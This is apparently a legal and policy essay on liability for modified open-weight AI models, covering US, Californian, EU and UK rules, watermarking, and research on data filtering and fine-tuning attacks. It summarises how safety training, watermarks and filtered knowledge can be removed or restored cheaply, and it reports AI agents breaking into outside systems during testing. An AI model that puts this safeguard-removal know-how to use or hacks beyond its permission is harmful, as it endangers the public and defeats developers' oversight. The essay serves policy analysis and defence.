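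Congress took up liability more urgently after AI agents at several companies broke into outside computer systems during testing. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were considering a duty of care for developers, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the override could have prevented states from adopting the Future of Life Institute's bills.

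The talks stalled within two weeks. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, as saying that he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had no agreement. The committee would not act before the November election.

Hawley pursued a narrower bill. At a hearing on 30 September, he called for holding companies liable for recklessly designing AI agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), most of his Republican colleagues on the subcommittee were more concerned about falling behind China. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers. The next day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that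 Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill imposing criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents.

The incidents behind that bill involved agents that companies ran themselves. A court applying it to open weights would have to decide whether publishing a model with easily removable safeguards is reckless design. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who argues that companies can no longer plead ignorance after several such incidents. A claimant could make the same argument against a lab if people had already removed the safeguards from its earlier models. Existing federal hacking law is hard to apply to developers because prosecutors must prove that the access was intentional, but it applies well to the attacker in the variant.

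In October Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, circulated a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Roll Call reported that AI executives signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in late September, and that President Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

### Better testing, fewer releases and foreign models

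Liability for harm from foreseeable alterations gives a lab reason to take precautions before it publishes the weights, while it still has full control of them. The lab can test whether its safeguards can be removed, leave out especially dangerous training data, or keep a risky model closed. No one else in the chain can take those precautions. The argument for developer liability is strongest for capabilities that could cause mass casualties, where one bad release can outweigh the benefits of many good ones.

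The same rule works less well for ordinary injuries, because the app company can usually prevent them at the lowest cost. The model bill covers everything from a chemical burn to a disrupted power grid, so it would expose labs to many claims over harms they are badly placed to prevent.

Some labs would respond by publishing the weights of fewer models, much as suppliers of materials stopped supplying makers of medical implants. Outside researchers would then be unable to examine the weights directly and would have to rely on whatever access the company allowed. That loss matters most for the strongest models, which are the ones such rules would discourage labs from publishing.

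The effect on misuse depends on what people use instead. Let s be the probability that a lab keeps publishing under the new rule, r the share of harm that its improved safeguards prevent, and m the harm from the models that would replace its own, relative to its harm today. Expected harm, as a proportion of the present level, is then

s(1 − r) + (1 − s)m.

Suppose the lab has an even chance of continuing and its improvements prevent 20% of the harm. If the replacement is equally harmful, total harm falls by 10%. If the replacement is 30% more harmful, perhaps because its developer did less safety work, total harm rises by 5%. These figures are invented, but they show that a shift to foreign models makes people less safe only if the replacements are sufficiently more harmful. The calculation leaves out the benefits that people lose when a useful model disappears.

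Such a shift would be easy, because Chinese labs already publish many of the leading open models and American developers often build on them. The model bill would apply to a foreign lab whose model injured a resident of the state, but the resident would struggle to collect on a judgment if the lab has no American assets and its home courts will not enforce it. American labs would bear most of the cost of the rule, while some of their competitors could ignore it.

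The AI LEAD Act's rule for deployers limits that advantage among businesses, since a company that built on an unreachable lab's model would take on the lab's liability. The rule does not cover a private person who downloads the same model and runs it at home. If the attacker in the variant had used a merge descended from a Chinese model, the stranger would again have a valid claim against a lab that could not be made to pay.

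## Duties on the sites that host models, and on people who pass them on

A judgment against a distant lab may achieve little, but many open models reach users through a handful of large websites. These sites can take a file down the same day, whoever uploaded it and whether or not that person runs a business. From 1 January 2027, California law will bar sites that offer model weights or source code for download from knowingly providing a generative AI system that fails to place certain labels in its output.

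The labels apply to images, video and audio, so the rule would not have affected the text model in the drain-cleaning app. But the rule gives the host a duty whether or not anyone sold the model.

### The two disclosures

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* came into operation on 2 August 2026. It applies to a "covered provider", meaning a person who produces a generative AI system that has more than a million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in California. A covered provider owes two kinds of disclosure:

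- A manifest disclosure is a label that people can easily notice, identifying the content as AI-generated. The provider must offer it, and the user decides whether to include it.
- A latent disclosure is hidden in the content and names the provider, the system and the time of creation. The provider must always include it and, as far as technically feasible, make it permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.

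Covered providers must also offer a free tool that detects their latent disclosures.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), signed on 13 October 2025, added the rule for hosts. It defines a hosting platform as a website or application that lets Californians download a system's source code or weights, whether or not they pay. The definition has no minimum size and includes sites that host only their owner's files. Someone who modifies an image model and posts it on a personal website would therefore be a host, and would know whether the model adds the disclosures. If they uploaded it only to Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have the host's duty instead.

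### Which models a host must remove

A host may not knowingly offer a system that "does not place disclosures pursuant to Section 22757.3", but Section 22757.3 applies only to covered providers. A hobbyist whose image model has 50 users is therefore not required to include disclosures, but it is unclear whether a host must still remove the model for lacking them.

Taken literally, the ban could cover every generative system, including language models. No language model places these disclosures in its text, because the Act doesn't require them there, so hosts would have to delete every language model. A court would surely avoid that result, and could do so by limiting the ban to systems that produce images, video or audio, however few users they have. The bill's history gives this reading some support, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025),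 a July 2025 analysis of an earlier version, described the ban without any user threshold.

A narrower reading takes "pursuant to" to mean "as required by", so that hosting a model breaks the rule only if its provider was required to make disclosures. Mayer Brown (2025) paraphrases the ban as covering "the disclosures required under the existing AI Transparency Act", which fits this reading. The ban would still add to the provider's own duty, because it would help when the provider is abroad and the host is not. It could also catch altered copies, because under the Act's licensing rules a system that a licensee has modified still counts as the licensed system.

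| Upload | Ban limited to covered providers' systems | Ban on all image, video and audio systems |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that produces only text | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hobbyist's own image model without disclosures | Allowed | Banned once the host knows |
| Covered provider's image model with the disclosures removed | Banned once the host knows | Banned once the host knows |
| Small fine-tune that keeps the disclosures | Allowed | Allowed |

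The narrower reading fits the wording better and is manageable for hosts, though a cautious host may prepare for the broader one. Neither reading is easy to apply to open weights. Hugging Face can count downloads, but nobody can count the monthly users of a model that people run on their own computers, so a host may not know whether the original developer is a covered provider.

### What "knowingly" requires

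The version the Senate committee analysed did not contain the word "knowingly", so a host would have had to check every upload. The final text doesn't define the word. California's criminal code uses it to mean knowledge of the facts, not knowledge that the act is illegal. If a court borrowed that meaning, a host would break the law only if it knew that a particular model lacked the disclosures.

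A detailed complaint with sample images would probably give the host that knowledge, but general awareness that many hobbyist models add no disclosures probably would not. This gives hosts a poor incentive to wait for complaints rather than test uploads, because what they learn from testing can make them liable.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and the state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for it. For providers, large online platforms and camera makers, each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation. The California Legislature left hosts out of that rule and did not explain how to count their violations. If each model counts as one violation, 200 models would cost a host $1 million. If each download counts as one, a single model with 10,000 Californian downloads would cost $50 million. The ban has not yet taken effect, so no court has decided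 how to count them in an enforcement case.

### Whether the disclosures survive modification

A program usually adds a label after the model has made the picture, for instance in the file's metadata. The model's weights cannot do this by themselves. The code released with the image model Stable Diffusion also added an invisible watermark after the picture was made, and a user could switch it off by disabling one line.

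Developers can build a more durable watermark into the weights. Many image models first produce a compressed version of a picture, which a separate part called the decoder expands into the final image. Fernandez and colleagues, in *The Stable Signature* (2023), trained the decoder to leave the same 48-bit pattern in every picture. Suppose a detector accepts a picture when at least 41 of the 48 bits match. The chance that an unmarked picture passes by accident, if each bit matches half the time, is

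Σ C(48, i) / 2^48, for i from 41 to 48, ≈ 3 × 10^−7,

or about one in three million.

Most community fine-tunes change the part that produces the compressed picture and leave the decoder alone, so this kind of watermark often survives them. But someone who wants to remove it can swap in an unmarked decoder, and Hu and colleagues showed in *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) that further training can also remove the pattern while keeping the pictures' quality. A fixed pattern is also the same in every picture, so it cannot record when somebody made each one. Published weights can therefore carry only part of the latent disclosure, and the host would have to decide whether that part is enough.

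### Passing the duty down by licence

The California Legislature also used contracts to reach people who receive a model from a covered provider. The provider must require its licensees to preserve the system's ability to add the latent disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer add the disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Public authorities can seek a court order and legal costs against a licensee who keeps using it, but not the $5,000 penalty.

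This works for a business customer with a signed agreement, but it fits poorly with ordinary open licences such as Apache 2.0, which grants its copyright permissions irrevocably and lets people remove any feature. A covered provider that wants to publish an image model would have to write a special licence, and would still have nobody to send the revocation to if it knew the modifier only by a screen name.

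The provider could instead tell the host that an upload is a stripped copy and that the licence has been revoked. The host would then have the knowledge that triggers its own duty. The two rules may work better together than either does alone, but a provider will seldom have to revoke a licence if it never looks for stripped copies.

### What hosts already remove, and where it goes

Hosts were removing models long before California's rule. Hugging Face's content policy bars, among other things, sexual content that involves minors or was made without consent, and the site relies heavily on users to report violations. It also scans uploads for malware, but those scans check for hidden code and don't test how a model behaves.

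In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that the video maker Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned on posts from an internet forum known for racist abuse. People could still get it from the Internet Archive or by torrent, which shares files directly between users' computers. In 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and other users uploaded a copy to the site again.

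Civitai, a site that specialises in image models, carried out the largest recorded removal. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt had counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for imitating identifiable people, with nearly 15 million downloads. Most were on Civitai, and 96% imitated women. In May 2025 Civitai banned such models under pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of the removed models.

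The difference between 35,000 and 5,000 suggests that the ban reduced what was easily available, though the counts used different methods and 404 Media may not have found every copy. Payment companies acted without waiting for any new duty on hosts. But they have leverage only over sites that take payments, so they have little effect on a torrent or a free site. They can also object to lawful material, and the people who uploaded it can't appeal to a court.

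### American immunity for hosts

Section 230, a US law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Most claims against a host for leaving a user's upload online therefore fail. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court held that this protection applies even if someone had warned the host about the upload. The main exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property.

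Hugging Face would have a strong defence if the drain-cleaning customer sued it over the merge, because weights are data that a user uploads and the site stores. The customer could answer that the merge is a product and that the host helped distribute it. A similar argument succeeded in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), where a Californian appeals court let a woman sue Amazon over an exploding laptop battery from an outside seller. But Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it, and hosting a free download involves much less. A host has a weaker defence for a model it compresses, modifies or runs for users on its own servers, because it then helps to create what users receive.

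Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws, so a host could use it to challenge California's ban. In *HomeAway v. City of Santa Monica* (2019), home-rental sites challenged a rule against taking bookings for unregistered properties. They lost because the rule concerned the bookings, and the sites could leave the listings online. A model host has no such separate transaction, so to comply it must remove or block a file that a user uploaded, which looks much more like a publisher's decision. California can reply that its rule concerns how a system works, regardless of what the uploader meant to express. The host seems to have the better argument, but no case about model weights settles the question.

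### The EU's conditional protection

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for what users store as long as it does not know that the material is illegal and removes it quickly once it finds out. For damages claims, it also loses this protection if it knows of facts that make the illegality obvious. Hosts must give users a way to report illegal material, and a precise enough report can count as knowledge. Governments cannot require hosts to monitor everything they store.

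The protection covers "information", which is broad enough to include a file of weights. Whether the weights are illegal matters more. No EU rule bans the first user's uncensored fine-tune as such, so a report about it would not oblige the host to act, though the host may remove it under its own terms. This is different for systems covered by the EU's new ban on generating child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people who have not consented. But an uploader could still argue that weights alone are a model and not yet a "system".

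### A British offence that needs no market

The UK has gone further for models designed to create child sexual abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing for creating such images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, which covers weights and adapters. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

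A person can commit the offence without selling anything or acting as part of a business. Someone who fine-tunes a model for this purpose at home commits the offence even if they never share it, and so does anyone who knowingly downloads such a model. By contrast, the EU's AI Act usually places no duties on a private individual who modifies a model.

The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that making or possessing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, was already illegal, but the models optimised to produce them were not. It reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage increase it gives implies a figure of 13 for the year before. The charity also found an anonymous page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

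According to the factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers whose models other people misuse. The wording supports this, because a general image model is not "made or adapted for use for" creating abuse images merely because it can produce them. A prosecutor may have more trouble with a merge of two pornographic models that somebody labelled as suitable for anything. Such a case would probably depend on the model's name, its training images and the uploader's messages.

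The offence has been enacted but may not be in force. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page. In late August the official text still marked the provisions for England and Wales, Northern Ireland and Scotland as prospective, meaning not yet in force, and the one for England and Wales takes effect only when a minister appoints a date. A related measure on "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images, has been in force since 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on that measure in October.

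### British hosts and testers

Hosts get an exemption similar to the EU's. A site doesn't commit the offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was when it arrived, and promptly removed it or blocked access once it found out. Everyone else faces a stricter test and must prove that they had no reason even to suspect what the file was. If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person can be guilty too. Running or moderating an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse is a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years. It also still had no start date in August.

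Testing is harder to protect, because showing that a model can make child abuse images means making one. The government said in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that developers could not do this safety testing without risking prosecution. The Act lets ministers authorise testers by regulation. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, Hanson (2025) describes extending the scheme to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. According to a UK Parliament memorandum, the scheme is meant for organisations with a legitimate need to test image generators to prevent crime.

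An independent researcher without authorisation still has a defence to the new offence if they can prove the work was for preventing or detecting crime, but few volunteers will want to rely on that in court. This weakens one of the usual advantages of open weights, that anyone can examine them. The host would also take a serious legal risk by running a suspicious model to see what it produces, so it has to work from the file's name, its description and reports from authorised organisations.

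### How much a host can check

A quick test of every upload would be relatively cheap. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.15 million model records that Hugging Face gained in 2025 would take about 96,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $190,000 at $2 an hour. The real cost would be higher, since some models need several chips and others don't run without manual work.

The harder problem is knowing what to test for. Automatic checks work well for a watermark because the host knows what should be there. They are poorly suited to catching the missing warning about chlorine gas, because the host, unlike the app company, did not know what people would use the merge for. Making the host liable for every injury would therefore give the duty to someone who can rarely foresee the harm.

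Strict liability would also change where people upload models. A host that could owe unpredictable damages for each model might accept files only from established companies. Harmless hobbyists would lose a place to publish, while people with something to hide would use torrents, private chat groups or sites in countries that ignore the rule. Those places often have no page for posting a warning and no record of the parent model. Researchers who now count downloads and trace variants would also lose track of models shared there.

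A duty to act on specific reports carries less of that risk, and hosts could do more than delete the reported file. If a user reported that the second user's merge left out chemical warnings, Hugging Face could put a notice on the merge's page and on the page of every model that names it as a parent. The app company might have read that notice before choosing the merge. The attacker in the variant would have ignored the notice, and removing the merge would have stopped that attack only if no other site had a copy and Hugging Face removed it before the attacker downloaded it.

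## Duties before release, when weights cannot be recalled

A host can act only once the files are online, when other people may already have copied them. Before release, the developer has the only copy and can still test the model, retrain it or decide not to publish. A duty at that stage helps only if the developer can take measures that work. Experiments published since 2025 suggest that developers can make safeguards harder to remove, but rarely hard enough to stop a determined person.

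### A framework for developers who give up control

In November 2026 Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published advice for developers of open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts an earlier framework. Many of the earlier measures depended on the developer still running the model after release. Customer checks, filters and withdrawals do not work on other people's copies, so the new framework changes the measures at each stage.

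| Stage | What changes for open weights |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Include misuse the developer cannot see, and safeguards lost by accident in ordinary fine-tuning |
| Setting thresholds | Treat a lower level of dangerous capability as too much |
| Analysing the model | Test the most dangerous version that others could make, and give auditors full access to the weights |
| Deciding on release | Choose between full release, staged or restricted release, and no release |
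| Reducing risk | Filter the training data and build in safeguards beforehand; afterwards, rely on hosts and on tracing derivatives |
| Governance | Modifiers, hosts and deployers set up internal processes of their own |

Capability thresholds are stricter for open weights for two reasons. A closed developer's filters and account checks reduce some of the risk, so a closed model can be more capable before it is too dangerous to offer. A developer of open weights must also consider how a skilled team could modify the model, because that team may upload its version for others to use. Suppose a company treats a closed model as dangerous once it solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and sets the limit for open weights at 40%. A model that solves 35% as released, but 45% after the company fine-tunes it for hacking, would exceed the open-weight limit.

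Tse and colleagues give no such figures. They ask developers to consider a model's abilities, who is likely to misuse it and the settings in which it will run, and to weigh these against society's capacity to withstand the harm. Two honest developers could do this and reach opposite conclusions, and each has an interest in concluding that it can publish.

The assessment puts a model in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer can publish a green model in full, provided the risk remains acceptable even for uncensored versions. It restricts or stages the release of a yellow model and suspends the release of a red one. Staging lets a developer reconsider at any point before it publishes the weights. In August 2026, Z.AI described a staged release of GLM-5.3 in which vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after completing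 its safety evaluations.

After release, hosts and the companies that deploy the model become responsible for identity checks and usage monitoring. Tse and colleagues want these businesses and the modifiers to have internal governance suited to their roles. Hugging Face or the app company in the drain-cleaning chain could realistically do this, but the two users have no organisation to govern. The framework also covers only models close to the most capable in existence, so it probably excludes the lab's model.

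Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies an open model for harmful purposes. Their advice binds nobody, including Z.AI.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A later user cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed text related to biological threats, using a list of keywords and, in one version, a small classifier that kept harmless documents that the list had flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

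The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge back into the filtered models. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the knowledge either. The test questions covered safe topics that stand in for dangerous ones, so the results are indirect evidence about weapons.

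*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing this filter in ten thousand steps would cost less than $100 for someone who had suitable text and knew how to train a model. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the model's original training tokens. A person who trained on them would still be about 600 times below the EU's one-third threshold for becoming a provider.

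Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that work with protein sequences instead of ordinary language. They trained models of up to 3 billion weights without data on viral proteins, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left other tasks largely unaffected. Further training restored the lost performance. The cost rose with the size of the model but was only $47 to $79 for the largest.

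Two other papers tried to strengthen filtering, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed words and word fragments instead of whole documents. Its largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training the model against the unwanted material while it learned everything else. At 1 billion weights, restoring the model's medical knowledge took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. If that factor carried over to larger models, restoring knowledge that would cost $100 after filtering alone would cost $2,000,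 which might deter a casual user but not an organised group.

Filtering also has limits that better methods may not remove. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions when given a passage containing the answer, so a model connected to a search engine may recover much of what its developer left out. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. They consider it unresolved whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from cybersecurity, since attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. Filtering may therefore do little to prevent an attack like the one that wiped the stranger's computer.

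Filtering knowledge out of a model protects against people who want to cause harm, but it could make matters worse for the app's customer, who may need that knowledge to avoid harm. Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave answers to ordinary health questions that were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. A model trained without chemistry might recommend mixing two cleaning products because it had never learned that together they give off chlorine.

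### Safeguards meant to survive further training

Developers can also train a finished model so that later harmful training either fails or ruins the model's general abilities. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fifteen such defences and tested six of them on four open models. Earlier evaluations gave the attacker a fixed amount of training, but this one let the same attack continue for longer, at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs.

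In all 72 cases, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one model at the highest learning rate, all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence kept one model's harmfulness low throughout, and some attacks also damaged the model's general abilities.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to the fact that a developer must settle on its defence before release, while an attacker can study the weights afterwards and decide how long to train. Training the defence for longer does not solve this, because the attacker can train for longer too.

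### Losing safeguards by accident

The first user in the chain removed the safety training on purpose, but ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had given almost no unsafe answers to harmful requests. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, up to 85.7% of answers to such requests were unsafe. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%, so a modifier who checked only task performance could easily miss the change.

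*SPQR* (2025) describes the same pattern in image generators. After harmless fine-tuning, the models produced harmful images again, while their pictures often matched the request as well as before or better.

Guo and colleagues found that the model still detects harmful requests after such fine-tuning. The fine-tuning mainly changes the last stage of the calculation, where detection would normally lead to a refusal. This explains why a few safety examples can restore the refusals, and an honest modifier who notices the damage can therefore repair it with little effort. However, these experiments measured refusals of harmful requests, not warnings, so a warning given to someone with a blocked drain may be more or less fragile.

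### Testing the worst version first

A developer cannot rely on its safeguards surviving release, but it can estimate how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version of the model that almost never refused, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

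OpenAI compared altered versions of gpt-oss with its closed o3 model, which it rated below its "High" danger level. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered models did not reach High in either field.

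The study is also relevant to filtering, because OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data before training gpt-oss. The model still did about as well in biology as one would expect from its general ability. Halving some of the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, so this result is compatible with the success O'Brien and colleagues reported.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. The comparison also measures only the danger that one release adds to what is already available. If ten successive releases each add 5%, the total rises by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though each release looks acceptable by itself. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

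Casper and colleagues think that judging the real-world risks of open weights requires testing deliberately altered models. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of other recent open-weight models had instead reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests, which does not show what an altered version could do.

### The case for holding back the most capable weights

A developer can delay releasing a model's weights but cannot recall them afterwards. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, favours open weights but accepts that if a model made catastrophe easier to cause, publication might be the last point at which anyone could intervene. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, calls each new open-weight model "another uncontrolled experiment on the public" unless safeguards and standards improve substantially.

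The experiments above support this view for the most dangerous capabilities. Most users have neither the skill nor the desire to remove safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, but a highly motivated few may have both. One of them can remove the safeguards and upload the modified model for others. The report adds that attackers may use open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models, so a release can also affect systems that developers still control.

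A simple inequality shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let b be the benefit people lose through a delay, p the probability that the extra time reveals a grave danger, and H the harm the developer would then avoid by not publishing. Waiting is better if

p × H > b.

If a delay costs users $100 million and the hidden danger would cause $100 billion of harm, waiting is worthwhile if the probability of that harm is above one in a thousand. The estimate of harm should include only harm that would not happen anyway. If another developer would publish an equally dangerous model a few months later, the estimate may be small, and much of the disagreement over restriction is about how often that would happen.

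### The case for publishing them

Open weights let outside researchers inspect a model and let hospitals or security teams run it on their own machines. Open weights matter most where there is no alternative. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with the chips AI needs. Elsewhere, downloading a trained model may be the only way to adapt one without sending data abroad.

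Gomes also expects restrictions to push people towards informal channels and foreign suppliers, where nobody can observe them. His evidence is indirect, because it concerns smuggled chips and employees who use chatbots their companies have banned. The worry is still reasonable, since a model file is much easier to smuggle than a shipment of chips.

Gomes's most distinctive argument is that restricting open weights does not address the fine-tuning that companies sell for closed models. He cites an experiment in which ten examples were enough to compromise the safety training of both Llama-2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one that the researchers modified through OpenAI's paid service. He concludes that a rule about publication does not fix the underlying weakness.

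This is a good reason to regulate fine-tuning services too, but a weaker reason to leave open weights unregulated. Both models are old, and a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data, test the result and close the customer's account. An open-weight developer can do none of this for a copy that someone else has downloaded. Still, closing the weights is not enough if the company sells unsupervised fine-tuning.

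Buytaert would let a government block a release only if there is clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would. His test puts the burden of proof on the government, which is reasonable for ordinary models. For the most capable ones, the developer may be the only party able to produce the evidence, so the test would work poorly unless developers were required to run worst-case evaluations and disclose the results.

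### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

Buytaert reports that more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights in 2026, after reports that American officials were considering limits on companies' use of Chinese open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, denied supporting a ban and called for mandatory safety tests of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, also prefers mandatory testing to a rule based on a model's country of origin.

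Governments have shown that they can stop a closed model quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help with open weights, but only at the right chokepoints, because the developer loses control of the weights once they are published.

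An American lab that has not yet published its model is one such chokepoint, since the government can find the lab and there is only one copy to control. A government could also forbid large companies to use a particular model and check that they comply, but this would not affect an attacker who runs the merge at home. It is unlikely to stop private downloads of a foreign model, since Qwen3.8-27B, at 56 gigabytes, fits on a cheap memory stick.

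Foreign developers also have commercial reasons to keep publishing. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's telecoms strategy because the developer gives the weights away, sells the technology around them and gains from its customers' dependence. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes a ban on Chinese models because it would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

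In the United States, a licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any such system should include free-speech protections anyway. Courts there are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication, so a duty to test and report would be easier to defend than a duty to get a licence.

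### What reasonable care could require

A law requiring safeguards to survive all later training would in effect ban open weights, because no developer can currently meet that standard for a capable model. A duty of reasonable care has to concern what the developer did before release. For a model near the frontier, it could require the developer to test deliberately altered versions, have outsiders check the results, and restrict or stop the release if those versions prove too dangerous. Few small labs could afford to test altered versions as OpenAI has, so the duty should grow with the model's capabilities.

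Filtering training data fits the negligence test well where it works. It uses less than 1% of the training computation and makes help with biological weapons harder to restore, so it is a small burden compared with the harm. A lab that skipped it for a highly capable model would need a good explanation. The same lab could reasonably keep its household chemistry data and much of its cybersecurity data.

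Courts often look at industry practice when they decide what reasonable care requires. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models, and proposes tiers of openness based on risk assessment. While such standards are lacking, a voluntary framework such as Z.AI and Concordia's could matter in a lawsuit as evidence of the precautions a careful developer would have taken.

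The experiments also show that a lab should expect some modifiers to weaken its safeguards without noticing. It could at least warn them and publish its safety tests in a form they can rerun. For honest modifiers, reasonable care might mean rerunning those tests after fine-tuning and adding safety examples to the training data if the model fails.

An injured person would still struggle to show that the lab's carelessness made a difference. If the lab had skipped filtering, it could argue that the attacker would have restored the filtered knowledge for $100. If it had left out a defence against harmful training, it could point to the 72 runs in which such defences wore down. These arguments are weaker against a claim that the lab should not have published the model at all, but courts may hesitate to accept that claim. A regulatory duty to test before release avoids this problem because the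 authority need not prove that the missing test caused an injury.
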